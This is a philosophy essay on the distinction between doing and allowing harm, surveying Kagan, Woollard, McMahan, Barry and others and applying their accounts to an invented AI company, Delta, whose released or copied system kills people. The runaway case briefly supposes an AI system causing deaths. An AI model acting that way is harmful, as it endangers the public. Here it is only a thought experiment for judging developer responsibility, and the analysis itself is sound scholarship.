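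After rejecting a series of tests like these, Kagan came to a version in which we imagine only the agent's behaviour being different. On this version, someone does harm if the harm would not have occurred had she not reacted as she did. This avoids the counterexamples about kings, since we no longer have to imagine a different heir to the throne or a man in a trance. But suppose someone refuses to save Maude from drowning. She would have lived if he had not refused, so by this test he does harm just as much as if he had pushed her in. The same is true of every ordinary case of allowing harm, because people allow only what they could have prevented. The test therefore fails to distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

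Kagan and Bennett both used difficulties like these to argue more broadly that no account can both match our judgements about cases and identify something that matters morally. Bennett's own definition is clear enough, but the proportion of an agent's possible movements that would be fatal seems to have no moral importance. We could add exceptions until a definition fitted every case, but then we would have to explain why those exceptions matter morally.

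Woollard thinks tests of this kind rest on a false assumption, that harm would not have occurred without the person who did it. An assassin does harm even if a colleague was ready to fire. Woollard suggests testing whether the fact about the agent's behaviour, rather than the harm, depends on the agent's existence. If a man had never existed, it would not be true that he pushed a swimmer under, but it would still be true that he didn't throw her a rope. This gives the right answer about the king, since it would still be true that he gave his brother no food. But it separates only action from inaction, so the donor who cancels her payment would still count as doing harm.

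Kagan's cases also bear on a common defence of AI companies. Amodei claims that a careful company at the front can make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist, which is the same comparison that Kagan started with. This may help to justify what such a company does, but it can't show that the company does no harm, since the king's wife is better off because of him and still has a wound in her leg. Similarly, if the world would have been safer without Delta, that would not prove that Delta did harm. If Delta had never existed, its engineers would have worked elsewhere and much besides the release date would have changed, as with the succession to the throne.

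On Kagan's final version, Delta does harm in the runaway and copy cases, but so does the licensing office that could have delayed everyone by ordering more tests. Anyone who adopts this version has to give up the contrast between Delta and the office.

### Woollard's chain of substantial facts

In *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard tries to complete Foot's account by explaining what makes a person's behaviour part of a harmful sequence. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, set out Woollard's definitions and raised several objections. In Woollard's account, a fact is substantial if it is positive, meaning it is about what is the case, or if it is negative but contrary to what we normally take for granted. An agent does harm if a complete chain of substantial facts connects her behaviour to a harmful effect on something that belongs to the victim, such as his body. She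 merely allows harm if she is connected to it only through a non-substantial fact.

On Woollard's account, someone who pushes a car towards a cliff does harm because the push, the rolling and the fall are all positive facts. Someone who fails to put a rock in its way is connected to the crash only through the absence of a rock, which nobody expects to be there. The absence of Foot's missing actor is a substantial fact because an audience expects him to turn up. Woollard makes an exception for a barrier that belongs to the victim. If the driver had put the rock there to protect himself and someone took it away, its absence would be part of the sequence leading to the crash. The same is true if the victim has a claim to the barrier that doesn't rest merely on needing it.

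Blair's most troubling cases involve expectations. Someone who detonates a bomb that sucks the oxygen out of the air kills the people who suffocate. They die from an absence of oxygen, but Woollard can count that absence as substantial because we normally take oxygen for granted. Blair then imagines a war zone where such bombs have been going off for years and no longer surprise anyone. On Woollard's account, a soldier who detonates one there would merely allow people to suffocate, which can't be right, because killing people does not turn into letting them die when it becomes common.

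Delta does harm in the runaway case on Woollard's account too, because it released the system, the system acted, and people died. In the copy case, two chains of facts connect Delta to the deaths. The first consists of the published method and the rival's use of it. These are positive facts, but it is disputable whether the chain can include somebody else's free choice. The second includes the missing safeguard. Nobody owned a safeguard that did not yet exist, and if people's claim to it rested only on their need for it, its absence is not substantial. If the lost time is all that connects Delta to the deaths, Delta merely allowed them.

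But if everyone took it for granted that companies wait for safeguards, a missing safeguard would be contrary to what we normally assume, and Delta might do harm by leaving people without one. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Woollard's later view that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. That seems sensible, but it raises a problem similar to the one in Blair's war zone case. The more careless the industry became, the less anyone would expect safeguards, and the easier it would be for each company to say that it had merely allowed a disaster.

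Blair raised another difficulty with the case of a man who pushes a car down a slope and starts a landslide. The landslide sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car, and the driver dies. The man surely kills him, although the causal chain includes the rock's absence. Woollard replied that the death would have depended on the push even if the rock had been missing for some other reason. This reply doesn't carry over well to Delta. If the safeguard had been missing for some other reason, rivals would have reached the same capability two months later, and people might have died then instead. By that reasoning, Delta would contribute to the deaths only through the missing safeguard, even in the runaway, where its own system kills people.

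### Why the difference might matter

Even if a definition fitted all our judgements, we would still need to know why doing harm should be harder to justify than allowing it. Foot argued that negative rights, which are claims to be left alone, are generally stronger than positive rights, which are claims to be helped. Interfering with someone interrupts what was happening and starts a new sequence of events, so anyone who violates a negative right does harm. This connects the moral difference with Foot's definition, but it doesn't explain why negative rights should be stronger.

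Quinn tried to explain why killing is harder to justify than letting die, using a man trapped on the road, as in Foot's jeep case. If killing were no harder to justify, the man could object to being killed only if he stood to lose more than others stood to gain. The balance of losses and gains would then protect him, and his own wishes would add nothing. Quinn concluded that the man's body would not really be his, since it would be available to the community for whatever use did the most good. For the body to be his, his say over it must sometimes outweigh the greater needs of others.

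Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn's argument supports giving some rights priority over others, but not negative rights in particular. We could give everyone a say by putting rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half, or children's rights ahead of adults'. These rules would be silly, but she did not see why the argument supported Quinn's own rule any better.

Woollard answers that a thing can stop being yours in two ways. Your car isn't really yours if other people may take it whenever they need it, or if you must check whether anyone needs it more before you drive to work. She calls it causal imposition when other people's behaviour intrudes on what belongs to you, and normative imposition when morality requires you to put what belongs to you at their service. To own your body you need protection from both, so others may not do harm to you and you may sometimes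 allow harm to them. Woollard still thinks that you must rescue a drowning child, because an occasional emergency leaves you in control of your body. Her account seems to meet Howard-Snyder's objection, because giving priority only to the upper half of your body would leave other people free to use your legs.

Kamm points out that someone we let die loses only life he would have had with our help, and that helping him would have interfered with us. She thinks these features can make letting die easier to accept, and that a killing that shares them is no worse than letting die.

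*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a two-step argument by Samuel Scheffler, based on the agent's responsibility. First, if you hold yourself to any moral standard, you accept the job of guiding your conduct by reasons. Guiding your conduct is something you do, not something you merely allow, so you already accept special responsibility for what you do. Second, our moral standards have to reflect this responsibility. If the only standard were to use every opportunity to bring about the best result, we would have to treat ourselves and each other purely as means to good results. But we don't decide whether someone deserves blame by asking whether blaming her would have the best result. Scheffler therefore thinks we need some distinction like the one between doing and allowing, though he leaves open which one. This argument may not be enough, because a person who decides not to throw a rope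 is also guiding his conduct, and we can hold him responsible for that.

### When the agent is a company

Although most of these arguments are about people, and a company has no body or life to protect, those about the victim apply equally to companies. The man on the road has the same authority over his body whether a rescuer or a delivery company wants to drive over him. Foot's negative rights, Quinn's argument and Woollard's case for protection from causal imposition therefore still apply against Delta.

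The permission to allow harm lets us refuse to give up our bodies and most of our belongings, because we have our own lives to live. Delta's computers would hardly be its own if it had to give them up whenever someone else needed them more, but it matters much less that Delta has things of its own. People created the company and gave it property for their own purposes, and they can change the terms. Its shareholders and staff do have their own lives, so their interests still count, but they would usually lose an investment or a job rather than part of their body.

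A company that says it merely allowed a catastrophe therefore gains less from that defence than a private person would. Doing harm is equally hard for both to justify, but allowing harm is harder for the company to justify.

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Kamm made a similar distinction about self-driving cars. Reasons not to do harm that come from the victim's moral status may apply to a machine as they do to a person, but reasons that depend on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

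Scheffler's argument is harder to apply to companies. A company can guide its conduct by reasons, at least in that its directors discuss what to do and adopt policies. But he also thinks we should not see agency purely as a means to good results, and people found companies as a means to something. We might decide how to treat Delta by asking which penalties would make the industry safer, without treating anyone as a mere instrument. His argument applies fully to Delta's directors and engineers, who have to answer for their own conduct.

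### The verdicts on Delta

The table applies each account to the two versions of the catastrophe and, for comparison, to the licensing office.

| Account | Runaway: Delta's own system kills people | Copy: a rival's system kills people | The office orders no extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot's sequences | Delta does harm | Delta probably allows harm | Allows harm |
| Quinn's most direct contribution | Delta does harm | Delta does harm | Allows harm |
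| Bennett's proportion of movements | Delta does harm | Delta does harm | Allows harm |
| Kagan's existence test | Delta does harm, unless its staff would have been as fast elsewhere | The same | Allows harm |
| Kagan's final version | Delta does harm | Delta does harm | Does harm |
| Woollard's substantial facts | Delta does harm | Depends on whether the chain can pass through the rival's choice | Allows harm, unless people expect the tests or have a claim to them |

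If Delta's own system kills people, the accounts agree almost completely. Each account has counterexamples, so it is reassuring that we don't have to decide which is right. Howard-Snyder suspected that "doing and allowing" refers to several overlapping distinctions rather than one, and this case falls where they overlap.

The copy is harder because the accounts use different criteria. Quinn and Bennett start from what Delta did, and publishing a method is both an action and a rather specific way to behave. Foot and Woollard also consider how the harm gets from Delta to the victims, which here is through a rival and an unfinished safeguard. On Kagan's final version, all that matters is whether different behaviour would have prevented the harm, so the office is condemned too.

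These verdicts can't simply be tallied, because the accounts disagree about how much the distinction matters. On Bennett's account, Delta does harm in the copy, but he thought that the difference between doing and allowing harm had no moral importance in itself. Woollard might say that Delta merely allows harm there, and for her that would matter a great deal. Kamm's reasoning makes even that verdict less favourable to Delta, because the people who die in the copy would have lived without any help from Delta if it had waited two months. Whether Delta does or allows harm, its conduct therefore lacks one of the features that Kamm thinks can make letting someone die easier to accept.

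## Harm that passes through lost safeguards and other people's choices

In the copy case, people die because a rival used Delta's method and because a safeguard was still a month from completion, though Delta never touches them. Much of the harm from hastening AI would probably come by one or both of these routes. A developer gives others less time to build safeguards, and it supplies tools that others buy, copy and misuse. Philosophers have studied lost protection mainly through stories about safety nets, and misused tools through stories about burglars, arms dealers and hired killers.

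### Taking away the net

The philosopher Jeff McMahan compares two cases in which someone removes a safety net. In the first, a person trapped on top of a burning building jumps. A firefighter has put a self-standing net underneath and turned his back, and the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. In the second, the firefighter himself moves the net because two other people need it at a nearby building. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* reports McMahan's verdict that the enemy does harm while the firefighter merely allows it.

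*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two further cases. In Impoverished Village, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to sign away a tenth of your income, which would save lives in a remote village. You phone and stop him. In Gallows, an innocent man stands on a trap door with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever. In both cases, someone removes something that would have prevented death, but phoning the accountant looks like declining to give to charity, while pulling the lever looks like murder.

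Philosophers have classified such cases in four ways. Quinn and Bennett count them all as doing harm, because the harm results from something the agent did, so they have to explain why the phone call seems so different from the lever. Samuel Rickless, in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011), sides with Foot and treats removing a barrier as morally equivalent to allowing harm. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our reaction to the net, and he sets Gallows aside because nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever. McMahan and Woollard think that some removals count as doing harm and others as allowing it. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland put removals in a category of their own.

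The way guns work makes Rickless's view harder to defend. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. If removing a barrier never counted as doing harm, many shootings would be cases of allowing someone to die. Rickless could reply, as he does about Gallows, that nothing threatened the victim beforehand. But then whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm depends heavily on whether a threat already existed, and developers who say that AI is coming regardless are claiming that it did.

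Woollard tested the explanation from malice with a case that has none. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. If the net under the jumper is his own, Woollard thinks he may take it, and that he merely allows the jumper to die. If the net belongs to the jumper, she thinks he may not take it, and that taking it does harm. His motive is the same in both versions. She admits that her classification feels strained when the reason is trivial. If he takes back his own net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame, many people would call him a murderer, though few would say that of a man who never brought the net. She explains this by saying that the difference between acting and not acting also matters morally, in addition to the difference between doing and allowing harm.

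On McMahan's own test, someone who removes protection merely allows the harm if he provided the protection himself and it either still needs something from him or is not yet working. The firefighter merely allows harm because he placed the net and nobody has landed in it. So do you in Impoverished Village, since the money is yours and has not yet left. The enemy does harm because he did not provide the protection he removes.

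Under this test, McMahan says, protection can still depend on its provider even when he has nothing more to do, so long as it uses resources that rightfully belong to him. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that we then have to know what someone is entitled to withdraw before we can say whether he killed, so calling his behaviour "letting die" can't help to show that it was permissible. A developer's argument would be circular in the same way if it claimed to have merely allowed a disaster because it used only its own computers. McMahan raised a different doubt in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), where he suggested that as we get clearer about the distinction between killing and letting die, the intuitions it supports may seem less well grounded than one could wish.

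### Enabling as a category of its own

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains how Barry and Øverland distinguish enabling harm from doing and allowing it. They ask whether the agent is relevant to the harm through something she did, and whether an intact sequence runs from that action to the victim. If Sue pushes a cart downhill into Bill, the answer to both questions is yes, so she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way, both answers are no, so she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, she has acted, but no intact sequence runs from her action to Bill, so Barry and Øverland say she enables harm.

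They have some evidence that people think this way. Almost everyone agrees about the push and the failure to help, whatever Sue knew and however hard it would have been for her to behave better. People disagree about the removed rock, and they are more likely to say that she did harm if she knew that Bill would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone.

*Responding to Global Poverty* argues that people should bear greater costs to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater costs to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. Someone who does or enables harm normally "gives rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine without her. Those who do harm also have more control over whether they give rise to cost. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* was not entirely convinced, objecting that we can't work out these costs without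 already knowing how far each agent was causally involved.

Their account of an intact sequence is easiest to apply to simple physical cases, where the sequence is a transfer of energy or a release of stored energy, as when Sue pulls away the rock that holds a parked cart in place. Woollard objected that a registrar who marries a couple and a person who sends money through an online bank are also part of intact sequences, though energy has little to do with either. The objection is especially important for AI because the harm might begin with a published file and end with a forged payment.

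Woollard also thinks that Barry and Øverland overlook who has a claim to the barrier. Victor is trapped on a slope below a rolling boulder that a parked car will stop. Bob has been bitten by a snake and will die unless he drives the car to hospital. Woollard thinks Bob may take the car if it is his own but not if it is Victor's, because taking Victor's car would be doing harm. Barry replied in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019) that Bob would enable harm by taking either car, but that taking Victor's is worse because it also violates Victor's property rights.

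Their disagreement affects what an agent may do to protect himself. Barry and Øverland think it is clearly impermissible to remove a rock to save your own limb from a runaway cart if removing it clears the way for another cart to kill someone. Woollard doesn't think this is clear at all. A company that speeds up AI development to protect its place in the market has less at stake than a limb, so it could not rely on her doubt.

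### Whether preparation time is a barrier

Delta's early success took away two months of preparation. Those months existed because the technical problem was hard and Delta's rivals were slow, not because anyone had set them up as protection. Delta therefore did not provide them. If we treat them as a barrier, McMahan's test implies that Delta did harm by removing them.

A company far ahead of its rivals might answer that it does provide the time, since everyone is safe while it waits. But by that reasoning, a man beside a boulder at the top of a hill protects the walkers below by not pushing it. In his 1993 article, McMahan also required that the agent not be causally responsible for the victim's need for protection. A company whose own system is the danger would fail that requirement.

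The safeguard was unfinished, so it was not yet protecting anyone either. That would help Delta only if Delta had provided the safeguard, but it does raise a doubt about whether there was any barrier to remove. The two months would have protected nobody if no one had worked on safeguards, so how much protection Delta took away depends on what other people would have done with the time.

Suppose villagers are building a flood wall that will be finished in June, a month before the river rises. In May, a man opens a sluice upstream and floods the village. He has drowned people, and it would be odd to say he merely deprived them of a wall. Suppose instead that he lures the builders away in May to build his conservatory, and the river floods the village in July. He has prevented a barrier from coming into existence, which Barry and Øverland would call enabling.

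When Delta's own system kills people, Delta is like the man at the sluice, and the unfinished safeguard does not make its action mere enabling. A company that hires researchers away from safety work is more like the man with the conservatory. Hall thinks the moral status of denying others a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. The villagers needed the builders but had no right to their work, because the builders were free to take other jobs.

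Anyone who says that Delta took preparation time that belonged to the public faces the same difficulty, because on Woollard's account people need more than need alone to have a claim to a barrier. She applied this to rich countries that negotiate trade agreements on terms that hurt poor ones, and thought their conduct would look much more like doing harm if the poor had such a claim to the protection they lost. A law that required tests before release would give the public such a claim to time to prepare.

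A promise might do this too. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people sometimes act on a reasonable belief that obstacles to harm will stay in place or that someone will put them there. If Delta had promised to wait for the safeguard and the researchers had planned their work around that promise, breaking it would be much more like driving away in Victor's car.

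### Tools in other people's hands

The copy case involves more than lost time, because a rival chose to build the system that kills people. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later act normally breaks the chain of responsibility if it is free, deliberate, informed and intended to bring about the harm. If a shop sells an axe to a man who murders his brother with it, the man killed his brother and the shop did not. A nurse who injects poison because someone has switched the labels does not break the chain, since she doesn't know what she is injecting.

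On this rule, the rival in the copy case probably doesn't break the chain either, because it wants to make money and has no wish to kill anyone. A terrorist who used Delta's method to kill on purpose probably would break it. So Delta would be more closely connected to deaths caused by a careless company than to deaths caused by a terrorist, even if it could foresee both equally well.

This result is less strange given that Hart and Honoré also allowed for other kinds of responsibility. Someone can be responsible for another person's free act because she persuaded or paid him to do it, or carelessly gave him an opportunity that people commonly abuse. If a house-sitter leaves the front door open and a burglar steals the silver, the owners may reasonably blame her, even though she didn't steal it.

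In one of Barry's examples, ten people vote on whether to hire a man to break a rival's legs. Eight vote in favour, and he does the job. He was free to refuse, but all eight share responsibility with him. Barry also discusses a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. He calls this enabling harm by knowingly providing the means, and thinks it a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm.

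An AI developer such as Delta is more like the arms seller than the eight voters. It takes money for the tool instead of paying for the harm, and it would prefer that nobody were harmed. But the arms seller knows what this customer will do, whereas Delta knows only that some of its many users may do something terrible. Much therefore depends on how Delta releases its work. If it publishes a general result that a rival later applies, the misuse may be foreseeable, but Delta has done little to invite it. If it gives away a complete system and encourages people to remove the restrictions, it has invited them to do things that it can't supervise. If it keeps serving a customer after learning what he is using the system for, its position is very close to the arms seller's.

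A person who misuses a tool may also wrong the person who supplied it. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* argues that if someone's conduct is wrong only because it risks enabling another person's wrongdoing, and it does enable it, the later wrongdoer wrongs her as well as the victims, because he makes her accountable for what he did. Suppose a shopkeeper carelessly sells fireworks to a teenager, who uses them to burn down a barn. The shopkeeper has a complaint against the teenager, which might affect which of them should pay more toward the barn. Delta might have a similar complaint against a criminal user. But the complaint does not clear Delta, since it arises only if Delta is accountable too.

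### Taking part and contributing

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit in a wrong. Christopher Kutz bases complicity on participation, so that people who intentionally do their part in a joint act share accountability for what the group does, even if the result would have been the same without them. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin base it on causal contribution, and think a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. A lookout who stands on a corner all night while nobody passes takes part in a burglary but contributes little to it, whereas a locksmith who sells the burglars their picks, knowing what the picks are for, contributes a good deal without joining in.

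Complicity requires a wrong to be complicit in, so suppose that Delta acts wrongly in hastening the dangerous capability. A supplier sells chips to Delta, as it does to hospitals, film studios and Delta's rivals. The supplier isn't trying to do its part in Delta's project, so a theory that bases complicity on participation hardly applies to it. Its contribution may still be large. If Delta would have gained only one month with older chips, half the hastening depended on the supplier. Whether the supplier deserves blame then depends largely on what it knew.

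An investor who puts up new money to train a system contributes directly, and if she also sits on the board and urges Delta to move faster, she takes part as well. An investor who buys existing shares from another shareholder gives Delta no money, so he adds very little causally, though he may have joined the project in Kutz's sense as a part-owner who hopes the plan succeeds. Both theories implicate a researcher whose job is to increase capabilities, at least if she understands the danger, because she knowingly does her part and her work brings the date forward.

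The theories can differ on a safety researcher at the same company. She works toward the same release as her colleagues, so on Kutz's account she seems to share in what they do together. On Lepora and Goodin's account, her responsibility depends on what her work achieves. She reduces the harm if she finds a flaw that delays the release, but she may speed Delta up as much as any engineer if her tests persuade cautious banks to buy the system.

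She might reply to Kutz that her joint project is making AI safe, and that the capabilities team has a different one. The reply has some force, but it also shows a weakness in judging people by the projects they take part in, because employees can often redescribe a project so that they are no longer part of it. Their causal contribution stays the same however the project is described, but it can be very hard to measure when the same work makes a system both safer and easier to sell.

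*Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) notes that when a company turns out to have been negligent, we regard employees who knew and said nothing as complicit. A safety researcher who hides an alarming test result is open to that charge even if the rest of her work lowers the risk, whereas a payroll employee who has never seen the result is not.

### When the work is already out

Delta can't take back a method that its rivals have copied, but it may still be able to prevent the harm. Its position is much like that of Hanna's poisoner, who can still warn the man about to drink from the teapot. If she keeps quiet, she fails to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, as *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains Hanna's view, but she doesn't kill him a second time.

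The philosopher Ingmar Persson imagined someone holding a gun who feels a spasm beginning in her finger. Unless she suppresses it, the gun will go off and kill Vic. If she does nothing, she lets herself kill him. Persson doubted that we can explain why this should be worse than letting somebody die of another cause. One possible explanation is that morality gives priority to what you are doing now, but he found it mysterious that the present moment should matter so much. Another is that you have a special responsibility for your own agency, past and present. This seemed self-indulgent to him, because it means caring more about the rights you violate than about equally serious violations by others.

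Both ideas appear to be needed to explain Hanna's two verdicts on the poisoner. The first verdict is that the poisoner must put her own victim before five strangers, which suggests that her earlier act still counts specially against her. The second is that she may not drive over anyone to reach him, which suggests that what she does now counts more than what she did this morning.

McMahan's view of a related case fits the first of these verdicts. Someone infects a man with a deadly disease, keeps the man alive by connecting him to his own body, and then disconnects himself. McMahan thinks that disconnecting in itself merely lets the man die, but that it may mean the agent killed him by infecting him. Likewise, if Delta paid for defences against its own method and then closed the programme to save money, we should not judge it as we would a donor who stops giving.

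Charlotte Franziska Unruh argued in 2021 that the spasm and teapot cases, contrived as they may seem, belong to a larger class of ordinary cases in which a long causal chain connects an agent to a harm in more than one way. Her example is climate change, where people who have already emitted carbon dioxide must decide whether to limit the damage to future generations. Delta is in a similar position. It published the method, and its engineers now understand the method better than anyone else. If it does nothing, it will be relevant to the deaths both because it published the method and because it failed to help.

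How much Delta owes depends partly on how we classify its earlier act. Barry thinks that someone who carelessly knocks a person into a pool must make very large sacrifices to save him, while someone who carelessly failed to warn him need not sacrifice as much. Barry and Øverland put people who enabled the danger somewhere in between. If Delta only enabled the danger in the copy case, it should still do more than a company that had no part in it. It might have to finish the safeguard and give it away, tell rivals and officials about the failures it has seen, or lend the defence staff and computers that its next product needs. Much of this would be optional for an uninvolved company.

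The duty has limits. A developer might argue that because it sped others up, it must stay at the front to make the technology safer. But Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field, so a company that stays ahead for this reason may endanger people again to protect them from what it did before. That is uncomfortably close to driving over someone on the way to warn the man with the teapot. The comparison isn't exact, because the company imposes a risk instead of certain death, and the people it endangers may be the same ones it hopes to save.

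A company that ought to slow down may also refuse. Barry uses the term "secondary responsibility" for what people should do given that they won't do what they ought to. An army that is going to fight an unjust war should still avoid killing civilians, though this does not make the war just. By the same reasoning, Delta should share its safeguard even if it keeps racing when it ought to stop.

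## Harm that would have come anyway, only later

A company is not cleared of blame for building a system just because a rival would have built it a little later, though companies that refuse to leave a race often offer this defence. Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, noted that no event makes someone die who would otherwise never have died, so every killer only brings a death forward. If that were an excuse, nobody could be guilty of murder. Someone who poisons a healthy man of thirty may take fifty years from him, while someone who smothers a dying patient takes an afternoon, but both have killed.

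### The April rains

Hastening an event usually counts as causing it, but delaying an event usually doesn't. In Bennett's example, heavy rain falls on a forest in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and lightning starts a fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have caught fire in May. The rain delayed the fire, but hardly anyone would say that it caused the fire. If there had been no rain and the forest had burned in May, we would say that the May lightning caused the fire, even if the June lightning would have started one anyway.

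Bennett used an example to show how firmly we hold that hastening an event counts as causing it and delaying it doesn't. Someone tells you that a man's movement affected when a stone fell off a wall, and asks you to guess whether he caused the fall. So far you have no basis for a guess. If you then learn that the stone would otherwise have fallen later, you will guess that he did, but if you learn that it would have fallen earlier, you will guess that he didn't.

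The asymmetry is hard to explain on the counterfactual theory, according to which a cause is, roughly, something without which the effect would not have happened. The philosopher Lawrence Lombard argued that an event's time is essential to it, so a fire in May would have been a different fire from the one in June. Combined with the counterfactual theory, this implies that the April rain caused the June fire, and Bennett thought we should not believe that, whatever theory implies it. Keeping half of Lombard's view, by saying that an event could have happened earlier than it did but not later, gives the right answers about the forest but leads to a contradiction.

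Bennett's example is a pebble on a wall that a wrecker's ball is knocking down. If a man kicks the pebble, it falls at noon. If a woman pushes him so that he misses, the ball knocks it off a few seconds later. The kick would cause the noon fall, so on the counterfactual theory of event causation that fall would not have happened without the kick, and the later fall would have been a different event. The push would only delay the fall, so the same fall would have happened without the push, and the noon fall and the later one must be the same event. Because these results contradict each other, Bennett concluded that the theory was mistaken. So when someone has only changed when an event happened, asking whether it would have happened without her may not tell us whether she caused it.

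One explanation philosophers have given for the asymmetry is tact. If a nurse's treatment delays a stroke by a month, saying that it caused the stroke may sound wrong only because this suggests that she did something bad. Bennett asked why it would suggest that, unless causing a stroke already meant bringing it forward. Another, practical explanation is that hastening an event closes off chances to intervene, while delaying it leaves them open, and we care more about losing such chances than about gaining them.

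A more exact proposal is that we call something a cause only if it made the event harder to avoid. The May lightning did this, because without it the forest would have burned only if the June storm had started a fire, and a lot could have changed in a month. The rain made the fire easier to avoid, because it left the forest exposed to one storm instead of two, so it doesn't count as a cause.

This also explains some exceptions. If a concert hall cancels a singer's December date and she sings there in November instead, the cancellation brought her performance forward, but she sang in spite of it. In one of Bennett's examples, a massage delays a patient's death and is still a cause of it. The massage saves him from a blood clot that was about to kill him, but it sets off something else that kills him two hours later.

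On this proposal, the hypothetical company Delta counts as a cause of the catastrophe even if rivals would have built the same capability two months later. Researchers might have finished a safeguard in those two months, so Delta made the catastrophe harder to avoid. If a government instead imposes a two-month pause and the catastrophe still happens, two months later than it would have, it would be strange to say that the officials caused the deaths, because people died in spite of the pause.

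The asymmetry therefore favours those who slow AI down, but they may still be responsible for some harms. If a pause stopped a careful company and let a careless one overtake it, and the careless company's system killed people, the pause would be more like the massage. Delaying a cure also differs from delaying a fire, because patients who die waiting for the cure die sooner than they would have with it.

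It would also be unwise to rely much on the word "cause". In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) doubts that there is a single causal relation for philosophers to analyse, and thinks they should describe the many ways in which events can be connected. If he is right, then even if we agree that Delta caused the deaths and the officials did not, we still have to ask how each was connected with the deaths. Officials can lift a pause that turns out to be pointless, but nobody can give back two months that people needed. This practical explanation of the asymmetry may be the most useful one for moral purposes, because it gives us a reason to care about it.

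### The second assassin

In other cases of pre-emption, the substitute would have brought about the same thing at almost the same moment. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where it stood. Suzy alone broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she had not thrown hers.

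The substitute need not be slower. In another of Lewis's examples, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same time. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because the major told them to, although the sergeant's order would have been enough by itself. Similarly, if Delta and a small company published the same method on the same morning, and everybody copied Delta's version because Delta led the market, Delta could not deny its influence by pointing to the small company. Lewis set aside cases in which nothing favours one candidate over the other. In those cases we may be unsure whether each is a cause or only the two together are, but we would not say that only one of them is a cause.

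*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an example by Frances Howard-Snyder in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the same victim to death in the same way at the same time. If agents merely allow any harm that would have happened without them, Franz merely allowed this death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder added that Hans's readiness to take his place "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

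Her other example targets Bennett's definition in terms of possible movements. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows he could turn his gun on Baxter, but he puts the thought aside and shoots Victor, who dies instantly. Most of the movements Sassan could have made would have left Baxter to shoot Victor, so on Bennett's definition Sassan merely allowed the death. Howard-Snyder thought it impossible to find a clearer case of killing.

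Bennett replied that, although nobody could have prevented Victor's death altogether, the relevant fact is that he died at a particular time, or no later than that time. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have let Victor live slightly longer, so Sassan did harm after all.

Howard-Snyder answered by changing the timing. Suppose Victor is exposed to gunfire for only a fraction of a second, and Baxter is nearer or has a faster gun. Baxter can then wait until it is too late for Sassan to shoot and still kill Victor at the moment Sassan's bullet would have. Unless Sassan stops Baxter, nothing he does changes even the time of death, but if Sassan shoots, he still kills Victor.

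Bennett's defenders might describe the event more narrowly still, as Victor's death by this particular bullet. But that doesn't help in a case where Baxter has a switch that will fire Sassan's gun if Sassan doesn't pull the trigger, because the same bullet would kill Victor anyway. They might also say the relevant fact is that Sassan, rather than Baxter, killed Victor, but the definition was supposed to establish that Sassan killed him, so it can't assume it.

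Bennett's reply would suit Delta's critics, since it makes timing decisive. But it also makes the verdict depend on when a rival would have reached the capability. Delta does harm if the rival would have got there two months later, and merely allows harm if the rival would have got there on the same day, although in both cases Delta's staff did the same work and the same system killed the same people. That seems wrong for the same reason it seems wrong about Sassan. The bullet travels from his gun to Victor whether or not Baxter is across the street, so the presence of a substitute doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it.

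The substitute is not innocent either. Baxter did not kill Victor only because he had no need to. Lewis has a similar case in which two terrorists plant unreliable bombs on two flights. One explodes, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The other bomb made that headline more likely but did not cause it. The man who planted it is surely no better than his colleague. Similarly, a company that loses the race by a week has not built the system that kills people, but it deserves little credit for that.

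### What a substitute does change

By Kamm's reasoning, a substitute might still remove part of what makes killing harder to justify than letting die, but not all of it. In the version with matched timing, Victor is no worse off than if Sassan had stayed at home. He loses only life that he could have kept if Sassan had helped him by stopping Baxter, which is one of the two features that Kamm thinks can make letting die easier to accept. The other feature is missing, because Sassan would have given up nothing of his own by not shooting.

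Hastening AI can bring forward a catastrophe that would have happened anyway, but it can also add to the chance of one that would not have. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that nobody could avert even with two more months to prepare, and Delta brings it forward by two months. Suppose the lost preparation also adds a 0.2 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise never have happened, and that the average person has 40 years left to live. (The 5 percent and the 40 years are invented, like the rest of Delta.) On average, each person loses about three days from the earlier date (5 percent of two months) and about 29 days from the added chance (0.2 percent of 40 years). Only the three days are harm that would have come anyway, and the loss from the added chance is about ten times larger.

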